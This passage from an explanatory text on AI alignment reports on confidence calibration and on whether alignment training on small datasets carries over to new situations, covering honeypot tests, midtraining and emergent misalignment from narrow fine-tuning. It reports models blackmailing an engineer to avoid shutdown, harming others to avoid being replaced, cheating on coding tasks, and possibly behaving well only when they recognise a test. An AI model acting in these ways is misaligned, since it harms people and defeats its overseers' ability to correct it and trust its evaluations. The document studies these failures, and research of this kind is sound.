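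A confidence estimator, like the model it monitors, can be unreliable when its training data is narrow. The largest errors came from applying a probe trained on mathematics questions to factual ones. The language models answer at least 93% of GSM8K questions correctly, so a probe trained on that dataset has few wrong answers to learn from. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b was right only 3.9% of the time, and the GSM8K probe's estimates were typically off by about 93 percentage points. The typical error fell to about 27 points when the probe's training data also included TriviaQA, where the model was right 65% of the time.

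### How many labelled cases are enough

None of the methods that do without local labels can confirm that its own assumption holds. A sample of labelled local cases can at least reveal whether confidence still matches accuracy, and for a large gap the sample can be small. If a model gives a confidence of c and its true accuracy is a, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

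n = [1.96 √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a))]² / (c − a)²

This uses the usual 5% false-alarm rate. For the model at the children's hospital, c is 0.88 and a is 0.70, so n is about 33.

| True accuracy when confidence is 88% | Gap | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18 points | 33 |
| 78% | 10 points | 98 |
| 83% | 5 points | 364 |
| 86% | 2 points | About 2,160 |

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for samples as small as 33. It also assumes the cases are independent, so 33 X-rays from three patients would not be enough.

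Correcting the gap takes more cases than detecting it. With 33 cases and 70% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 86%, which corresponds to temperatures from about 2 to more than 20. Yang, Wu and colleagues use a standard formula to decide how many times to sample a model's answers, and it applies equally to labelled cases:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / ε²

Here ε is the margin of error. The hospital would need about 323 cases to estimate an accuracy of 70% to within 5 points, and even then the temperature could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 6.5.

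These numbers apply to one population at one level of confidence. If children made up only 5% of a general hospital's patients, a random sample would need about 660 patients to include 33 children. The hospital could instead select just 33 children deliberately, but it would first have to suspect that the model's confidence was wrong for children.

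## Whether good behaviour taught on a small dataset carries over

Developers also use small datasets to teach language models how to behave, for example to be honest or to accept being switched off. They judge these models by their actions, which don't come with probabilities that could be compared with accuracy. The developer, rather than the model, may be overconfident. A developer who trains a model on one kind of ethical dilemma and tests it on similar dilemmas is much like a hospital that tests a diagnostic model only on its own patients.

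The usual measure is the misalignment rate, the share of test scenarios in which a model acts against its developer's intended values. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 scenarios of a test. If its true misalignment rate in such scenarios were 1%, it would get a perfect score only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly sure the rate is below 1%. But this holds only for scenarios from the same population as the test. In a different kind of situation the rate could be 50%, and the perfect score would be little evidence against it.

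### Whether 1,000 examples are enough

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 1,000 prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The paper's explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, so alignment only has to teach it which style of answer to give users, and a few examples can do that.

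The examples in *LIMA* were few, but the researchers deliberately chose diverse prompts and kept only the style of the responses uniform.

Judges' preferences can also overstate what such training achieves. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to new mathematics problems, although many were wrong. Neither comparison measured whether a model behaves well when bad behaviour would help it reach a goal.

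### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this. They used three sets of honeypots, scenarios that give a model a goal and a chance to pursue it unethically by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate was 22%.

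The researchers attribute the misbehaviour to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the honeypots the model acts by itself and uses tools, for example to read and send emails. They think that in such unfamiliar situations the model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, because it suggests that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name.

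They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypot tests and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of the assistant behaving well in such scenarios. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed how they generated the responses, giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts with the right decision. The new responses tended to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas many earlier ones had simply passed over the chance to misbehave. Training on the new responses cut the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated part of this comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference. The 3% figure comes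 from the best of several sets of instructions, all compared on the same test, so it is probably slightly optimistic.

### Advice to people with a dilemma

The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight asks the model for advice. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only has to talk about it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wonders whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The model declines to pick a threshold and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in charge of the decisions with the largest effects.

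| Training data added | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right decisions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right decisions with ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
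| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice therefore worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. This result is stronger evidence than the honeypot scores that the training carried over, because the honeypots closely resembled the other models' training data.

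Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the honeypots were responsible.

The last two rows of the table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a procedure to measure its effect. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each prompt, revised it, and drafted a response under instructions to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Claude then compared the response with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Skipping the prompt revision made no clear difference. Skipping the final rewrite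 raised the rate from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no added training. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or the tone, and the ablation doesn't separate these effects.

### Rewarding good traits in health conversations

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a different method in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), using reinforcement learning with a grader's scores as the reward. They generated realistic conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier exists, and a good answer retracts the claim.

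These conversations replaced 5% of a standard training mixture. The researchers compared the resulting model with a baseline trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing power. They also trained a version in which the whole 5% was health conversations, and tested it on evaluations unrelated to health.

| Domains in the 5% | Evaluations improved | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
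|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

The averages show that the health conversations had an effect well beyond medicine, but they cover different evaluations, so they don't show that health conversations alone worked better than a mixture. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the health conversations raised the score for not cheating from 0.136 to 0.400. Transfer also worked in the other direction, as a version with no health or science conversations in its 5% improved on health evaluations.

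To test whether the conversations or the rewards caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the one rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven, so exposure to difficult situations was not enough to produce the improvement.

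Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The multi-domain model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the multi-domain model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused.

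The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them, which is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of these, which counts against that explanation. But the average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 points. They may have measured harder problems or left less room for improvement, but a developer who relied on the 9.1-point average could still expect too much improvement in practice.

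Harmful instructions also had less effect on the trained model. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, a prompt telling the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. The error bars on all these comparisons reflect the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs, which can be large on unfamiliar inputs even when only the random seed changes.

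### Explaining the values before showing the behaviour

A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its spec, which might explain a rule and the reasons for it. They then fine-tune the model on example conversations that show the behaviour.

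In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The researchers had first trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. Like the CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, which left the agent's goal open, the cheese conversations left the choice of value open, and the documents influenced which value the model adopted.

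The researchers also tried midtraining on a safety problem. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on short conversations, then tested them in the role of a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

| Model | Original misalignment rate | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
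| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the examples included written reasoning. But it required 41 million tokens of documents, so only the fine-tuning dataset was small. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero without midtraining.

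Li and colleagues then compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules similar in length to the explanations. Both additions lowered misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

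### How well midtraining holds up

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reran the safety test on the models that Li and colleagues had released. Qwen2.5-32B had a misalignment rate of 3.3% with midtraining and 47.9% with fine-tuning alone, close to the published figures. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 10.7% and 14.0%, so midtraining helped much less.

The cheese result was less consistent. Documents about American values can make a model more pro-American by themselves, so Baines and colleagues checked whether midtraining and cheese fine-tuning together did more than the sum of their separate effects:

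score with both − score with midtraining only − score with fine-tuning only + score with neither > 0

The combined effect was clearly positive in six of 12 cases (two values in each of six models) and marginally positive in one. The data did not show a combined effect in the other five. Each result came from one training run.

They also designed a harder test in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and recent work, regardless of cost. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same crew. When the methods later led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

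Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other 98% of examples fitted both methods equally well, so only these 164 fine-tuning examples showed which method to use. A few careless examples could therefore undo a lot of earlier training if the rest of the dataset is ambiguous.

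A developer who only talked to the two models would probably have missed the change, because both knew the charter about equally well and endorsed following rules over making a profit at similar rates. Their stated values poorly predicted which crew they would choose.

Examples of misaligned behaviour also weakened the safety training. When they made up 2% of Qwen2.5-32B's fine-tuning examples, its misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining and from 44% to 65% without it. Midtraining still kept the rate lower, but it didn't make the model resistant to bad examples.

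Describing a rule without demonstrating it also had a limited effect. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning. The large model followed the remaining two in 53% of cases after midtraining on the whole charter, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller still when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the midtraining documents, leaving only descriptions.

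In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an even weaker effect. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The model trained on good behaviour did better on questions like those in the documents. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, it had no consistent advantage in conversations or when acting as an agent.

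Kutasov and colleagues got a better result by training a model on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's included no safety training. The documents also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

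### Why some narrow datasets carried over

In two cases, superficial resemblance to the test was a poor guide to what a model could learn from its training examples. Among Anthropic's datasets, transcripts of test-like dilemmas with the right decisions barely helped, while advice to users helped a great deal. Being unlike the test wasn't enough either, because the advice dataset did almost nothing until Claude rewrote the responses. Similarly, a weather model learned about intense cyclones from strong cyclones in another ocean, but not from storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure.

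Reasons may help because they rule out other explanations for a good decision. Suppose an assistant does its assigned task and never mentions the chance to sabotage a rival. Its behaviour fits both the rule "don't sabotage anyone" and the rule "ignore everything outside the assigned task". If the assistant explains why sabotage would be wrong, the first rule fits much better. This would explain the fall from 15% to 3%, although Anthropic's experiment did not test it directly.

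Another possible explanation is that the plain transcripts contained little that was new to the model. They seem to have been the model's own responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test scenarios. Training on answers a model would probably have given anyway may not change it much, just as fine-tuning on questions it can already answer mostly raises its confidence. The extra instructions produced responses the model was less likely to give by itself. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to train the model on equally unfamiliar responses that gave no reasons.

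The traits rewarded in OpenAI's health conversations also apply in many other domains. Admitting that a medical citation may be false is somewhat like admitting that a coding task is impossible. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many alignment tests depend on a few shared tendencies of this kind. When they compared scores across OpenAI's models, a single underlying factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. But the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, so success on one alignment test is weak evidence of success on another chosen at random.

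Pretraining had also exposed all these models to many examples of honesty, deception, blackmail and loyalty before the researchers added anything, and the health conversations were mixed into a training run that was 95% ordinary data. A small dataset may work by making an existing pattern of behaviour more likely rather than teaching it from scratch. The same could be true of bad behaviour, and narrow training on harmful answers can cause bad behaviour in unrelated settings. None of these studies varied the breadth of pretraining, so the importance of prior training is plausible but untested.

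### The case for broader alignment data

Developers can't list every situation in which a model might do harm, and a model trained on only a few kinds has to extrapolate to the rest. This is a reason to include more kinds of decision in alignment data, such as whether to resist shutdown or exceed the authority a user has given. It is also a reason to vary the circumstances of each decision, such as the length of the conversation and the tools available.

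Varying the circumstances can take little effort. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning conversations in which users made harmful requests, then added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. They left the users' messages unchanged, and the tools were never useful for the task. Even so, the model's behaviour in the honeypots improved somewhat faster during training than with the original conversations.

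Adding kinds of decision is more controversial. Supporters can point out that a choice about shutdown or seizing power may be rare in ordinary use but matter far more than most everyday requests. Leaving it to extrapolation from a chatbot's usual work seems careless. The main objection is that if developers train on the cases they use for testing, the test stops showing how the model will behave elsewhere. These invented misalignment rates illustrate the problem:

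| Training data added | Test scenarios | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test | 2% | 18% |
| More varied dilemmas, unlike the test | 6% | 7% |

A developer who saw only the test scores would choose the model with the 2% rate, although it would misbehave more than twice as often as the alternative in other situations. Before the training, the test was accurate for both models. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers call training on the honeypots risky because it can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A model could also learn that such scenarios are usually tests, and behave well only when it recognises one.

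This objection is to training on the test, so it doesn't rule out broader data. A developer can train on many kinds of dilemma and keep other kinds entirely for testing, as external validation does with hospitals. Holding back random examples of each kind would not be enough, just as testing on held-back patients from one hospital can't reveal a shortcut shared by all its X-rays. However, once developers add a kind of dilemma to training, they can no longer use it to test how the model handles unfamiliar ones. If they move the most important dilemmas into training, the remaining tests may be poor substitutes.

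The model never trained on the honeypots, but Anthropic's researchers used them to compare many datasets, and the results helped them choose the advice dataset. Repeated use like this makes a test somewhat less informative, so the broader automated assessment is a useful second check. The researchers consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known way of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, but they saw blackmail as a symptom of a wider problem.

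More variety in the training data doesn't guarantee that the training will carry over. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that more varied safety data made classifiers much better at detecting some unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, but made little difference for most.

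## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour in unrelated settings

Bad behaviour can also spread from a narrow dataset to unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a single task, in which programming requests were answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

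How often narrow fine-tuning leads to misaligned answers in unrelated settings depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and the eight questions, and the rate was 7.5% after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code.

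Betley and colleagues also trained models on nearly the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and what the code implies about its author seems to matter.

### A character that would write such code

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on a narrow fault strengthens a character that is likely to commit that fault and also behaves badly in other settings.

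Suppose a model gives 99.9% of the weight to a helpful assistant, who would write undisclosed insecure code 10% of the time, and 0.1% to a malicious character, who would do so 90% of the time. If the model updated these weights using Bayes' rule, each insecure example would multiply the odds of the malicious character by nine. Five examples would raise its weight from 0.1% to 98.3%. If the code were for a security course, a helpful assistant would write the flawed code about as often as a malicious one, so the weights would barely change. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this exact calculation, but it favours whatever makes the training answers more probable.

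In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this explanation. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to code. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, this result suggests that training strengthened something the model already had.

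To look for the source of the misalignment in the model's internal activity, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features that each respond to a certain kind of text. Of the 2.1 million features, the one with the strongest influence on misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

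Nadaf had a model with 14 billion weights read identical answers twice, once after an instruction that presented the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction that presented the speaker as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the differences also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without the broader misalignment.

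It is less clear where the character comes from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from them did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may blur the differences between characters as well as favouring a darker one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, say the explanation is still contested, partly because supporters of each account have tested it on different models and data.

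### Two of twelve open models

To measure how common emergent misalignment is, Schreiber and Goldstein took 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights and fine-tuned copies of each on 5,400 examples of either insecure or secure code. They used two random seeds for all but one model. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted emergent misalignment when the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the one trained on secure code. This comparison excludes harm that any fine-tuning on code would cause.

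Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. The last column gives the share of the insecure-coding skill that a model had learned by the last checkpoint (saved copy) that showed no significant misalignment.

| Model | Weights | Gap in score, by seed | Skill learned, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06, 4.42 | 93.3%, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02, 1.21 | 96.6%, 75.1% |
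| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant), 2.29 | –, 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant), 2.06 | –, 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant), 1.00 | –, 100% |

The gap tended to grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across these 12 models and GPT-4o, whose size the researchers had to estimate. They acknowledge that the few models above 200 billion weights drive the correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size among eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they couldn't test for a threshold at 200 billion. Their most affected model had only 14 billion. (It also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score.)

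The result of two in 12 therefore applies to insecure code and is not a general measure of how many models are vulnerable. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### Stopping early

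On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding skill before significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept at least 90% of the skill. Misalignment tended to appear late in learning the task, but not necessarily late in the training run. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40 with both seeds. A checkpoint also counted as "safe" if the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

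Stopping early worked less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the training progress on average, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of its task performance. The researchers note that reckless medical advice overlaps with the test's questions about harm and safety, so they were probably measuring some of the trained behaviour itself. Broader dishonesty was easier to avoid. In four of the six cases they analysed, stopping early prevented a decline on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and kept at least 90% of task performance.

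OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate of 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Whether this is the same process as rising confidence

Emergent misalignment appears while training is still lowering the cross-entropy loss. A language model's confidence can likewise keep rising as this loss falls, even after accuracy has stopped improving. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. When they varied the learning-rate schedule, they found no run that behaved much better than another while having a similar or lower loss.

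The training loss is enough to explain rising confidence, but it doesn't explain why training on code should change a model's answer about what to do when bored. Explaining that requires some link between the code and the answer, such as a shared character.

Misalignment may also begin before tests can detect it. In Nadaf's experiment, the first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable relative to aligned ones, and its effect was slightly larger than that of a first step on the same code with an educational purpose. A first step on ordinary chat had at least as large an effect, so this is a weak warning sign. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although they still found no misaligned answers in their test.

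Both processes respond to the same continuing pressure to lower the loss, so the parallel is more than a coincidence of timing, but nobody has shown that they share a mechanism. None of these studies measured calibration and misalignment in the same training run. One test would be to penalise high confidence on examples the model has already learned and see whether this delays or prevents misalignment.

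### Acceptable examples that cause harm elsewhere

Fine-tuning can cause this problem even when the training examples are acceptable, so filtering out bad examples doesn't solve it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (September 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on behaviour that was acceptable in its own context, using training sets of 1,000 examples each. They then tested the models in contexts where the same behaviour would be wrong.

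| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex for breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data and open-source code | Privacy of personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

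Unlike the insecure code, these examples had a narrow effect. No fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

The rates are high partly because the researchers paired test questions with training examples of similar structure and wording, then made the questions more challenging. Ordinary questions about equality would probably produce lower rates. Rewording the privacy questions reduced misalignment but didn't remove it. The effect also appeared with an existing public dataset, Dolly. Training on 391 Dolly examples in which the right answer was to choose among options such as vehicles harmed answers about fairness between groups of people more than training on 391 random ones did.

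Bakman and colleagues' explanation starts with how the model represents questions internally. A question about which calves to keep and one about which applicants to hire have a similar structure, so the model represents them similarly. In a simplified one-layer network, a representation h produces the output hW, where W is the layer's weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, the output changes by hΔW. The outputs for two questions with similar values of h therefore change in similar ways, so the change that produces the learned behaviour for calves can also produce it for applicants.

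Two interventions support this. The researchers measured the average change in the training questions' representations and added it to those of the test questions in the original model, which caused more misalignment than adding a random change. They also made the training questions' representations less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, which substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. However, this also made the models learn the training answers somewhat less well (a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94), which could account for some of the reduction.

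The misaligned behaviours in the three areas corresponded to nearly unrelated directions inside the model, so a shared malicious character probably didn't cause them. It looks more like the model took a shortcut and learned too broad a rule. The breeding examples fit both "choose by sex when breeding animals" and "choose by sex", and nothing in the data favours the narrower rule.

Adding 50 contrasting examples with good answers about privacy to the 1,000 training examples brought the misalignment rate back to about its original level. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce it. It can be hard to know which contrasting examples to add, since a developer who fine-tunes a model for farmers may not think to include questions about hiring.

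### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether the rate of a behaviour in the training domain predicts its rate elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable) advice in one domain. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then measured the behaviour in several domains. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to

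Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β measures how strongly an increase in the training domain carries over to other domains. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the training domain would give it 16% of the time elsewhere. If the training-domain rate were 84%, the rate elsewhere would be 42%, and if it were 98%, the rate elsewhere would be 73%.

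For each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit, typically explaining 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. Unsafe behaviour spread from extreme sports to medicine much less in OLMo-3-7B than in the other models, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66.

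Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the line, so when the behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned it less. This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's success with early stopping. But in the invented example, a 14-point drop in the training domain, from 98% to 84%, comes with a 31-point drop elsewhere, so stopping slightly early can still be worthwhile. The studies also used different data: Mukherjee and colleagues trained on advice rather than code, and early stopping had worked poorly on medical advice.

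For unsafe advice, the slope from medicine to do-it-yourself questions was 0.37 when fine-tuning updated only the last three layers, compared with 0.63 when it updated only the first three. Sycophancy spread almost completely in both cases.

The line is useful only after someone has measured both domains for several models. A developer can't use it to decide which unrelated domain to check first.

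### The width of the data and the width of the effect

A narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour broadly, as insecure code did, or in one neighbouring subject, as the breeding examples did. The broad effect can also be good, as with OpenAI's health conversations. Variety doesn't make bad data safer, since broad misalignment increased when Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples across four subjects. Developers therefore can't use the range of the training data to predict where a model's behaviour will change, and have to test it well outside that range.

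The measured effect also depends on the test. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across Domingues and colleagues' eight models on the usual eight questions. But on a separate test of discrimination, the rate of bad answers rose by 18% of the gap between its original level and 100%.

A fine-tuned model can also pass a test only because the questions don't resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when instructed to format its answers as Python text. Fine-tuning on the educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed harmless, also made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

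Later training on good examples can hide misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, models could pass the usual test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Tests after narrow fine-tuning should therefore include unrelated questions both in ordinary wording and in the format of the training data.
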